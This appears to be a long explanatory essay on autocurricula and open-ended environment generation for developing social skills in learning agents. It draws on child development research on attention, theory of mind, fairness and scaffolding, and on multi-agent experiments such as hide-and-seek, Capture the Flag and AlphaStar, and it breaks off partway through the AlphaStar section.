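# Autocurricula and open-ended environment generation for social skill development

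## What is an autocurriculum, and why would a learning agent need a social one?

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that a learning system produces for itself, without anyone writing or ordering them in advance. For example, when two chess programs learn only by playing each other, each improvement in one gives the other a harder opponent. AI researchers took up the idea because learning programs tend to stop improving once they have mastered the challenges their designers built, and designers can build only a limited number.

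The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, the opening chapter of a teaching guide, introduces the basic terms. The agent is the learning program, and the environment is the world it acts in. At every step the agent receives an observation of that world, often an incomplete one, and picks an action. The environment then changes and yields a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode, r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T. To make later rewards count for less, the sum can multiply each r_t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. A co-player is any other agent acting in the same environment.

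Nothing in this scheme keeps an agent learning forever. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent in a small, unchanging world usually settles into the same actions in the same states, generates no new data for itself, and stagnates. A task can also be so hard that random actions never earn a reward, so learning never starts. The standard remedy for that is a curriculum, an ordered sequence of tasks, such as a small maze first and the full maze later. But *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) points out that someone has to design the progression, and that the hardest maze limits what the agent can learn.

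### The problem problem

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue that if intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, then making agents more intelligent requires more environments, of more kinds. Building them is about as laborious as designing video games, a bottleneck called the "problem problem".

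Their example is a game of Go with one player missing. A single player places black stones on the usual 19 × 19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones. A learner will find that by trial and error, and after that more practice can't make it any cleverer. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the board is the same and the aim is much the same, but the white stones block black's expansion, and the result is a game that has occupied people for millennia. The opponent creates the extra difficulty, so nobody has to design it.

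AI companies now spend money on the problem problem, because they train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing a bug in a codebase or building a table in a spreadsheet. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, heard a going rate of $200 to $2,000 per task, and around $300,000 for a good replica of a product like the messaging service Slack. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Even a well-made task stops being useful as the model improves, because the usual training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, and a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several of the interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested dropping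 a task once the rate reached about 70%.

### Exploration by exploitation

Leibo and colleagues propose a solution based on evolution. Nature has no environment designers, but one species' innovations keep changing the environment that others must adapt to. For example, early photosynthesizers added oxygen to the air, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

Learning agents can do the same to one another. Suppose a co-player uses strategy A, and the learner has found the policy that earns the highest return against it. When the co-player switches to B, another policy would earn more than the learner's current one. Leibo and colleagues call this change in the relative value of policies a challenge. As the learner adjusts its policy to increase its return, it reaches parts of the game it had never visited. Once it responds well to B, B no longer works well for the co-player, which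 then changes its strategy in turn.

They call this "exploration by exploitation". In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent must divide its effort between exploiting what it already knows and exploring, which means trying things that will probably fail. Here the agent only exploits, and it meets new situations because its environment keeps changing. This also has an advantage over artificial curiosity, in which designers reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that those designers still have to decide in which direction the agent should explore, whereas a rival sets the direction by targeting whatever the learner currently does badly.

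The simplest way to arrange all this is self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent is always of about the right strength because it is the learner itself. Past versions matter because a learner that trains only against its latest self can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without making lasting progress. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar danger, "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to beat anyone else. To avoid this, OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Each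 older version had a score that fell whenever the current agent defeated it, so the agent rarely played opponents that had become too easy.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far this can go. Leibo and colleagues thought self-play seemed to keep producing new ideas in games as large as Go or chess. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, including Leibo, are more pessimistic about two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They argue that as skill rises in these games, the policies worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and the agents' experience stops being new. They expect lasting innovation only outside such games.

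The 2019 paper is a manifesto that argues largely from biology and other people's experiments. Its answer to whether autocurricula will generate enough diversity is "Perhaps not," since other animals also live among rivals and did not invent agriculture. The paper speculates that humans avoid cycling through the same solutions because culture preserves old ones for later generations to build on, and it lists how to reproduce this in software among its open questions.

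### Challenges from outside and from within

The challenges described so far come from rivals. Leibo and colleagues call these exogenous because they arise from competition between units at the same level, such as two players or two ant colonies. An endogenous challenge arises inside a unit, when its parts compete or fail to coordinate. Cancer is an example because some of the body's cells multiply in a way that harms the body.

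A village with a common pasture is a more familiar case. Each herder gains by grazing one more animal, but if they all do so, the grass runs out. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do. No herder can escape it alone, because one person's restraint makes too little difference. Enough villagers have to change their behaviour together, usually through an institution such as a rule with penalties for overgrazing. That rule may create a new dilemma over who enforces it.

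The two kinds of challenge train different skills. An agent facing a rival only has to play better, while an agent on the common pasture has to get other agents to change their behavior and keep it changed. The second skill is much closer to what people usually mean by social skill.

Most of the celebrated autocurricula sit on the rival's side of this line. Rosseau and colleagues go through the earlier multi-agent work and find either pure competition or fixed teams, with cooperation inside the team and competition outside it. Human loyalties are messier: a person may be on good terms with two neighbours who cannot stand each other. To get something similar, Rosseau and colleagues gave each agent a string of artificial genes and added to its reward the rewards of the others, weighted by relatedness:

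r*ᵢ = rᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼ rⱼ (summing over all other agents j),

where hᵢⱼ is the fraction of genes that agents i and j share. They then had 64 agents play prisoner's dilemmas, two-player games in which helping costs the helper c and brings the other player b. Agents learned to help a partner roughly when h was greater than c/b, which matches Hamilton's rule, the biologists' condition for when helping relatives can persist.

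That is a graded set of loyalties, which team games do not offer. The agents' social behavior was still limited, because they learned a habit for each partner but kept no record of what that partner had done before. The authors hope that richer environments will lead agents to develop increasingly clever strategies, but this is a hypothesis, and they had not yet built those environments.

### The other engine

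A sequence of challenges can also adapt to the learner without a co-player. This requires only a generator, a second program that picks or builds the next environment based on how the learner is doing.

In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, for example, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) train a team of agents on a small battle from the video game StarCraft. They then give recordings of the team's play, its win rate and a list of earlier battles to a language model that accepts video, and prompt it to recommend the next battle. The aim is a task that is neither too easy nor too hard for the team at its current stage of learning. In one case the team had a win rate of zero, but the recording showed that it was close to winning, which the win rate alone could not show. The agents had gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost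 to a single remaining enemy. The model recommended staying with the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

The 2019 definition of an autocurriculum required several units adapting to one another, but the word is now used more broadly. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, apply it to a language model whose own performance decides which problems it trains on. An automatic checker marks the model's answers, and a teacher supplies worked solutions only for problems the model gets wrong. For an idealised class of models, they prove that the number of worked solutions needed grows roughly as d, a measure of the class's complexity, whereas ordinary training needs about d/ε to reach an error rate of ε. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% would take about ten times as many solutions under ordinary training, but hardly any more with the autocurriculum.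 The model has no other agent to deal with in this setup.

An autocurriculum can come from co-players that adapt or from a generator that supplies environments, and some systems use both. With co-players, the novelty comes from other learners pursuing reward. A generator can vary only what its designers have made variable, so if that is just the terrain, the agent will get harder terrain.

### Open-endedness

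The hope is that either engine will keep running, a property usually called "open-ended". *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended to an observer if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. The observer sees everything the system produces up to time t, then tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. The size of the error is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes its average over chance.

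- The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the history makes the prediction better.

A television showing random static fails the first test, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and then has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the second, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows all of aeronautics. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. Hughes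 and colleagues estimate that AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from a vast number of generated 3D games, remained open-ended for about one month of training, after which the novelty began to level off.

The definition lets the observer choose how to measure the error, and therefore which features count. A system could keep producing new landscapes forever while its inhabitants behaved exactly as they did on the first day, and an observer who cared about landscapes would be right to call it open-ended.

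### Why the social part matters

One reason to want a social autocurriculum comes from a proposal to make future brain-like AI safe by giving it something like humans' innate social drives. These are built-in reward signals that would make other people matter to the agent, much as hunger makes food matter. The drives would have to combine with experience to produce values, as they do in a child. Biology lends the idea some support. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues observe that cooperating animals rely on pre-wired hormonal and neural systems, which in mammals bond mother and infant and, by extension, friends and allies. But a drive to care what others think would do little for an agent that grew up alone in a maze. Its developers would need to give it a social world to grow up in, and building one by hand would run into the problem problem.

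Whether an autocurriculum could supply that world depends on the kind of difficulty it produces. Physical difficulty, such as a gap almost too wide to jump, remains even when the other agents are gone or follow a fixed script. Strategic difficulty arises when others adapt their play to gain reward, as an opponent in Go does. Social difficulty also requires others to have beliefs and wants that the agent cannot see, remember how it treated them, and enforce norms when it breaks them. Go has great strategic depth, but a Go program doesn't hold past treatment against its opponent. A system that generates new challenges without end may therefore give the agent only harder terrain and stronger opponents, with no social challenges.

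## What social challenges does childhood supply, and in what order?

Developmental psychologists know roughly when children learn to handle each kind of social problem, from holding a parent's attention in the first months to turning down an unfair advantage in middle childhood. Anyone giving a learning agent something like a childhood can use these findings as a benchmark. Most of the ages come from studies of children in rich Western countries, and individual children may be months or years ahead or behind.

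### The first two years

A baby's earliest social problem is to keep another person engaged. The baby coos, the mother smiles, and the baby coos again. Psychologists call the mother's smile contingent because it depends on what the baby has just done. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* describes the still-face procedure, which psychologists use to test whether babies notice this contingency. An adult plays with the baby, then suddenly freezes and stares with a blank face. Babies look away, smile less, become distressed and often cry. When the adult starts responding again, they keep avoiding the adult's eyes and stay upset for some time.

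Babies also try to restart the exchange when their mothers' faces go still. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* measured the sounds that babies and mothers made before, during and after the still face. Babies as young as three months vocalised for longer while their mothers were unresponsive, and kept this up or increased it once their mothers responded again.

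Yato, Tanaka and colleagues (2010), in *Infant Responses to Maternal Still Face at 9 Months Predict Social Abilities*, followed 231 Japanese children and found that their reactions to the still-face procedure at 9 months predicted how well they dealt with a caregiver at 18 months. This is only a correlation, and a baby's temperament could account for both.

At around four months, babies turn much of their attention from faces to objects. Wood, a psychologist who studied tutoring for decades, says in the 2002 talk *The Why?* that the next step comes at about 8 to 10 months, when babies begin to look back and forth between an object and a person. If a toy is out of reach, they look at someone nearby while stretching for it. This is the beginning of joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. The baby now has to keep track of what someone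 else is looking at as well as whether that person is responding.

Helping follows about a year later. Wood describes an experiment by his colleague Ken Kaye with toddlers between 18 months and 2 years old. Kaye showed one toddler how to get cookies out of a transparent tube by pressing a lever, and let the child eat its fill. He then brought in a second toddler, who didn't know about the lever and grew frustrated. The first child often helped without being asked. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested helping more formally and found that 22 of 24 children aged 18 months helped an adult at least once, for example by handing back a clothes peg he had dropped. They seldom did so if he had thrown the peg down on purpose, so they were responding to what he wanted.

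Toddlers also quarrel, mostly over toys. A child playing alone only has to reach the toy. If another child wants it too, the first one has to grab it, wait, offer a swap or fetch an adult, and will probably have to deal with the same child again tomorrow.

### Pretending and playing by rules

From about age two, children increasingly pretend together. If one child decides that a banana is a telephone, the game works only if the other goes along with it. Both have to keep to an agreement that they couldn't learn from the banana itself.

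Children soon begin to enforce such agreements. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught 2- and 3-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing", then had a puppet join in and play it wrongly. The 3-year-olds often told the puppet it was making a mistake, and the 2-year-olds objected less explicitly. They defended the rule even though the puppet's mistake did not harm them, and even though they had learned the rule only a few minutes earlier and it had no purpose outside the game.

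### What other people believe

Understanding that other people have minds of their own comes in steps, which psychologists study under the name "theory of mind". Wellman and Liu (2004) gave 75 children aged 3 to 5 a set of short stories acted out with toy figures and pictures. Five of the stories formed a scale:

| Step | What the child has to see | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Someone who likes carrots will choose a carrot, even if the child prefers cookies | 95% |
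| Diverse beliefs | Someone who thinks the cat is in the garage will look there, even if the child guessed the bushes | 84% |
| Knowledge access | Someone who has never looked in a drawer doesn't know what is in it | 73% |
| False belief | Someone who sees a closed plaster box will expect plasters, even if the child knows there is a toy pig inside | 59% |
| Hidden emotion | Someone can feel sad and look cheerful | 32% |

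The order held for individual children as well as on average, with about 80% passing every task up to some point on the scale and failing every task after it. One plausible reason is that the later tasks require more of the child. In the diverse beliefs task, nobody knows where the cat is, so the child only has to accept that someone else's guess differs from their own. The false belief task requires the child to know the truth and set it aside. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) puts the understanding of other people's desires at about 18 months and false belief at 4 or 5 years. Some researchers think infants' gaze shows that they already grasp false beliefs in some form, but experiments have given conflicting results.

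The order isn't the same everywhere. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia. Most of the sequence was the same, but the Chinese children understood knowledge access before diverse beliefs. *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* found the same reversal in Iran, although Iranian and Australian children progressed equally fast overall. The order probably differs because children first learn about the mental states that the people around them talk about. Chinese parents talk to their children more about what people know, while American parents talk more about what people think.

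Deaf children provide stronger evidence that other people supply part of this development. Peterson, Wellman and Liu (2005) found that deaf children with hearing parents go through the steps in the usual order but much later, and some reach in adolescence steps that hearing children reach before school. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently show no comparable delay, so deafness itself can't be the cause. The delayed children missed years of conversation about why people do things, and wanting company and living among people did not make up for it.

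### Fairness

Babies seem to expect fair shares years before they will give up something of their own to share fairly. According to *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference*, 19-month-olds look longer when one puppet receives both of two items than when two puppets receive one each. Psychologists interpret the longer look as surprise.

Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, had 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8 divide sweets between themselves and an anonymous partner. Because the partner would never know who had decided, a child could not share in the hope of a later favour. Each child made three choices:

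- In the sharing game, the child chose between one sweet each and two for itself with none for the partner.
- The prosocial game offered one sweet each, or one for the child and none for the partner. Being fair cost nothing.
- The envy game offered one sweet each, or one for the child and two for the partner.

When the partner came from their own playschool or school, 8.7% of 3- to 4-year-olds shared even though it left them with less, compared with 22% at ages 5 to 6 and 45% at ages 7 to 8. In the other two games, the younger children chose more or less at random, while about 80% of the oldest chose equal shares. In the envy game, that meant denying the partner an extra sweet, even though the child would have lost nothing by allowing it. So the children were developing a preference for equality more than a general wish to be kind. They also mostly favored their own group, and at ages 7 to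 8 only 12% shared with a child from another school. The groups were small, with 23 children in the youngest. Other researchers later found a miscoded variable in the data, but correcting it did not change the main conclusions.

Swiss children may not be typical. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject an offer of treats for both. If the child rejected it, neither got anything. Some offers were equal, and others gave the deciding child one treat and the partner four, or the reverse.

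In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that left them worse off than their partner. They did so by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by about 10 in the Mexican village. Children in just three of the societies (the United States, Canada and Uganda) also came to reject an offer of four treats because the other child would get only one, and they did so several years later than they rejected the worse offers. Children elsewhere may learn to do this as teenagers or adults. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in Finland, where children as young as 5 preferred throwing away a spare item to keeping it.

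The two kinds of rejection probably have different causes. A child who refuses one treat so that a rival won't get four could be protecting its status, which would make sense in any competition. Protecting status doesn't as easily explain why a child would refuse four treats when the other would get one. Blake and colleagues suggest that children need some cultural input before they do this, such as adults who insist on equal shares or peers whose good opinion matters more to a child than the treats. They also point out that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. If they are right, years of competing for treats wouldn't be enough to teach a child to refuse the larger share.

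### How other people adjust the difficulty

Other people usually make these problems easier for a child. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the best-known account of why this matters. His "zone of proximal development" is the gap between what a child can do alone and what they can do with guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. Companies that train language models follow a different rule of thumb and look for tasks that the model already solves some of the time. A child working alone may always fail a task in Vygotsky's zone, so a teacher who looked only at the unaided success rate would reject it.

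Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied this guidance by having a tutor help 30 children aged 3 to 5 build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks. She let the children do as much as they could, gave verbal hints first and stepped in with her hands only when the hints failed. She also got the children interested, simplified the task, pointed out what mattered and kept their frustration under control. The researchers called this support "scaffolding" because the tutor removes it as the child's skill grows.

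These observations led to the rule that a tutor should give more help after a failure and less after a success. Wood and two other colleagues tested it in 1978 and reported that children taught this way did far better than children taught by three other methods. But the experiment had only 32 children, eight for each method. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues repeated it in *What it takes to tutor* (2025) and found no benefit. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, they rebuilt the wooden puzzle, trained several tutors and taught 285 children. Children whose tutors followed the rule did no better than children who only watched a demonstration, got only verbal instructions, or had tutors who switched between a lot of help and very little. The tutors followed the rule about as faithfully as in 1978, 68.9% of the time compared with 70%.

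That is good evidence against the rule, at least for teaching three-year-olds a building task. Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention, and she suspects that this age group isn't ready for lessons this closely managed. Wood himself had come to doubt that the rule was simple, because he could no longer say how long a tutor should let a learner struggle before stepping in. Nobody has shown that adjusting help is useless in general, and the experiment didn't involve a social problem. But the popularity of scaffolding doesn't prove that it works, and designers who borrow the rule for artificial agents shouldn't assume that psychologists have validated it.

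People constantly adjust to children, whether or not this speeds up learning, and other children do it too. Wood describes a pair of 6-year-olds in a pretend shop who had to decide whether they could afford an eraser costing 18 pence. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded that they couldn't. The girl picked up the coin, said "10", counted on slowly through the pennies, and explained why the pennies were different. Then she let him try. The next day he could do it alone. Nobody had asked her to teach, though the researchers had picked children on the verge of understanding, and most of the helpers were less skilful than she was. Even 4-year-olds speak more simply to younger children than to their peers.

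Play-fighting also matches the challenge to the child, but without any teaching. In a review of research on physical play, Pellegrini and Smith (1998) describe how stronger children handicap themselves by holding back or letting the weaker child win. If they won every time, the weaker child would stop playing. The stronger child just wants the game to continue, and the weaker one gets an opponent of about the right strength.

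This helps answer an objection from the anthropologist David Lancy, who has argued from a large body of ethnography that adults in many societies rarely teach children deliberately. They expect children to learn by watching, imitating and joining in, and many would find it odd for a parent to sit on the floor and coach a toddler through a puzzle. If he is right, scaffolding looks more like a custom of educated Western families than a universal feature of childhood.

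Lancy's evidence counts against the tutor with the blocks as a model for all childhoods, but tasks can be adjusted to a child without a tutor. Lancy describes a "chore curriculum", in which a small child carries a little water in a small container and gets a bigger one as it grows. The adults want the water, but the child still gets a task graded to its ability. Groups of mixed ages also give younger children easier parts in a game. *Universality without uniformity*, which compares infants in urban Germany and rural Ecuador, cites evidence that caregivers respond contingently to babies about equally often across cultures, though some rely more on looking and others more on touch. This leaves a weaker version of Vygotsky's idea, in which the people around a child have their own reasons to keep it involved and therefore ask of it roughly what it can manage. An artificial co-player might do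 the same if it needed the learner's company or labour, even if nobody had built it to teach.

### Five marks of a childlike social challenge

The sequence and the ways in which people adjust it suggest five marks to look for in a generated environment:

- The challenges are graded, so that mastering an easier social problem brings a harder one within reach.
- Others adjust the challenges to the learner, easing off or demanding more according to how this particular learner is doing.
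- They arise within lasting relationships, which the learner can damage and repair.
- Success depends on what others believe and want, and the learner has to infer this from what they do.
- Norms govern what people do, and those who break them meet objections, sometimes from people who lost nothing by it.

A learner might not need all of these features of childhood, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The delays among deaf children are strong evidence that exposure to talk about beliefs and wants matters. Studies of children who grew up in institutions, without stable caregivers, suggest that lasting relationships matter too. The case for adjustment is weaker after the failed replication, although a beginner will learn nothing from a problem that is far too hard.

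### Physical, strategic and social difficulty

An environment can be full of other agents and still have few of these features. We can tell how much of its difficulty is physical, strategic or social by imagining the co-player replaced and considering what would still be hard.

Two children want a turn on the same playground swing. If a machine replaced one of them and followed a script, occupying the swing for exactly two minutes and then leaving whatever anyone did, the other child would still face the physical difficulty of climbing on and keeping their balance.

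If an equally skilled stranger replaces the machine, the learner has to outrun or outwit someone who responds to its moves, which adds strategic difficulty. This idealised opponent is as fast and clever as the original child and wants the swing just as much, but has no history with the learner, will never meet it again and doesn't care about playground rules.

In the final case, the original child replaces the stranger, which adds social difficulty. She remembers that the learner pushed her off the swing yesterday, and she believes it's her turn because a teacher promised it to her while the learner was indoors. Her friends will complain if anyone jumps the queue, and she may not come to the learner's birthday party. The learner could get the swing by outrunning her, but that would make the rest of the week worse.

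The test compares what a learner has to master, and success rates alone can mislead. A kind older sister might give up the swing, so the learner would succeed more often with her than with the stranger, but it would still have to learn what she will tolerate and how to stay on good terms with her.

A feint in hide-and-seek is harder to classify. A girl opens the shed door, then hides behind the hedge. The seeker sees the open door and searches the shed. The open door wouldn't affect a script that checks every hiding place in a fixed order, so the feint isn't part of the physical difficulty. It would still fool an equally skilled stranger, which makes it strategic. Yet it works by giving the seeker a false belief, and understanding false beliefs is one of the milestones of social development.

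The girl may have learned only that seekers tend to go towards open doors, a useful habit that an agent could pick up through trial and error without representing anyone's beliefs. Changing what the seeker knows would test this. For example, the girl might notice the seeker watching through a gap in the fence as she leaves the shed. If she understands why the trick works, she will give it up at once, even if this has never happened to her before, whereas if she has only the habit, she will go behind the hedge as usual and get caught. But an agent that has played millions of games may have learned about gaps in fences too, so one such test isn't conclusive. Several unfamiliar ones would be more convincing.

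In hide-and-seek, a feint by itself counts here as strategic difficulty, because even a girl who fully understands the seeker's mind is only competing over information, although she is using a skill that social life also needs. The difficulty becomes social when it matters who the seeker is. Her brother may remember the shed from last week. Or he may be three years old and about to cry because he never finds anybody, in which case her best move is to let a foot stick out from behind the hedge.

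## How does competition between learning agents produce new skills?

In the best-known experiment on autocurricula, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). The agents earned reward only for hiding and finding, yet they learned to build forts, break into them with ramps and eventually ride on top of boxes, which the researchers had not expected.

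### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

Each game took place in a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls in random positions. The agents could move around, grab an object in front of them, and lock it in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40% of the game, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, each hider received +1 at every time step if all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the arena, so agents gained nothing just by touching a box or a ramp.

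At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to spend the preparation phase building a fort that the seekers couldn't enter, by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp up to the fort and jump in. After only about 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.

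The researchers expected no further strategies, but after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began dragging a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing onto the box and "surfing" on it to the fort. The simulator let agents move even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could move the box by holding on to it. The hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes before they built their fort. Their reward still kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

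This is what Leibo and colleagues meant by "exploration by exploitation", since each team only tried to beat the other. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents that earned reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved the boxes a lot when only new box positions counted as unfamiliar, but much less when anything new about the arena counted. The seekers and hiders had not needed researchers to specify which kinds of novelty mattered.

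The sequence required a lot of computing. With the standard settings, reaching the fourth stage (locking the ramps away) took 132 million games and 34 hours. The algorithm updated the agents after each batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Batches of 32,000 also worked, but more slowly, and agents trained with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached the fourth stage. Training also used a second network, which could see the whole arena and estimated how well each agent was doing. When the researchers limited this network to what the agent could see, the agents did not get past using ramps with the same amount of computing.

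Random variation mattered too. With random walls, all six stages appeared even in games with one agent per side and seven boxes of fixed shapes. With no interior walls, games with fully varied teams and boxes produced four stages, and one-on-one games produced only two. One plausible reason is that a random layout sometimes leaves a box where a small push blocks the seeker's view, so the hider discovers by accident that the box is useful. Competition pushed the agents to change, and the variety from a simple generator made useful changes easier to find.

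### Teamwork without a social life

The hiders divided up the work. They often fetched separate boxes for the same fort. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. In a simpler arena, one hider dragged the ramp indoors while its teammate pulled a box out of the corner and passed it over.

This is skilled coordination, but the hiders had no reason to turn against each other. They shared one reward and, in the main experiments, ran on copies of the same policy. They also kept no memories of one another between games. Replacing all the other agents with equally skilled strangers, as in the playground example, would have changed nothing. The difficulty was physical, in working out what boxes and ramps could do, and strategic, in keeping up with opponents who were working out the same things.

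In one variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. The agents faced no social consequences for winning this way, whereas children who did the same would have trouble finding playmates afterwards.

### What carried over to other tasks

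To test whether the skills learned in hide-and-seek were useful elsewhere, Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and agents previously trained on curiosity rewards.

| Task | What the agent had to do | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
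| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slower to learn |

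When Baker and colleagues retrained agents from each of the six stages on five tasks, agents that had never used a tool did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Performance on counting was best at the first stage and then declined. Only the navigation and memory tasks improved as training went on, with the final agents doing about 20% better than first-stage agents on lock and return. This pattern is odd if each stage really added a skill, because agents that had learned to build forts should have excelled at building a shelter. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned useful skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse, but five tasks with a few training runs each can't support a strong conclusion.

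None of the five tasks included another agent, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a hider understood that a seeker could be mistaken or had only learned which positions tended to lead to reward.

The researchers wrote that the space of strategies was "inherently bounded and likely will not surpass the six modes", but they hoped that richer environments would allow more. DeepMind later included a version of hide-and-seek in XLand, its large collection of generated games.

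### Why one rival is not enough

The hide-and-seek agents went through six stages using self-play against their current policy. In many other games, this makes the learner cycle through the same strategies, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. Each switch looks like progress because it beats the agent's latest copy, but when the agent switches from paper to scissors, it loses to the rock player it had just learned to beat.

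One remedy is to train the agent against an equal mix of all its past versions, a method called fictitious self-play. If the history contains one rock player and one paper player, rock scores −½ on average, scissors 0 and paper +½, so the agent sticks with paper. As more paper players join the history, scissors becomes the best choice, and later rock does. The history approaches a third of each. Against that mixture, every choice averages zero, so the agent gains nothing by switching between them.

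Most games are too complicated for a simple average over the past to work well, so researchers train populations of agents. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags in a maze or a rocky landscape. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and every match took place on a new map. A matchmaking system chose teammates and opponents of similar skill, so the result was usually uncertain.

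It is hard to tell from the result of a five-minute capture-the-flag match which of an agent's thousands of actions helped. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. An evolutionary process adjusted these rewards by replacing agents that won fewer matches with slightly altered copies of agents that won more. The agents put a high value on picking up the flag early on, and later gave more weight to tagging opponents and preventing captures.

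On maps that neither side had seen, pairs of these agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of experienced human players. Faster reactions explain some of this, since the agents responded to a new opponent in about 258 milliseconds and people took 559. But the agents won more often even after the researchers reduced their tagging accuracy to roughly human level. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games.

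Capture the Flag is a little closer to social life than hide-and-seek because the agents had to play with changing partners. They could also cooperate with human teammates they had never met. But the agents did not form attachments to their teammates. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag. They mostly dropped this tactic later, when others worked better, and defended their home base more.

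### A league of specialists

Forgetting is especially harmful in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army. Ground troops may lose to aircraft, which lose to some other army, but a beginner using aircraft does worse than an expert using ground troops. As DeepMind (2019) explains, a learner therefore concentrates on strategies that are easy to improve and neglects harder ones, which then look even worse because nobody has practised them.

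Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by giving their agent, AlphaStar, a league of opponents with different jobs. The league trained twelve agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They played partly against themselves and partly against past players, and most often against those that still beat them.
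- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses. They didn't have to be good against anyone else.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

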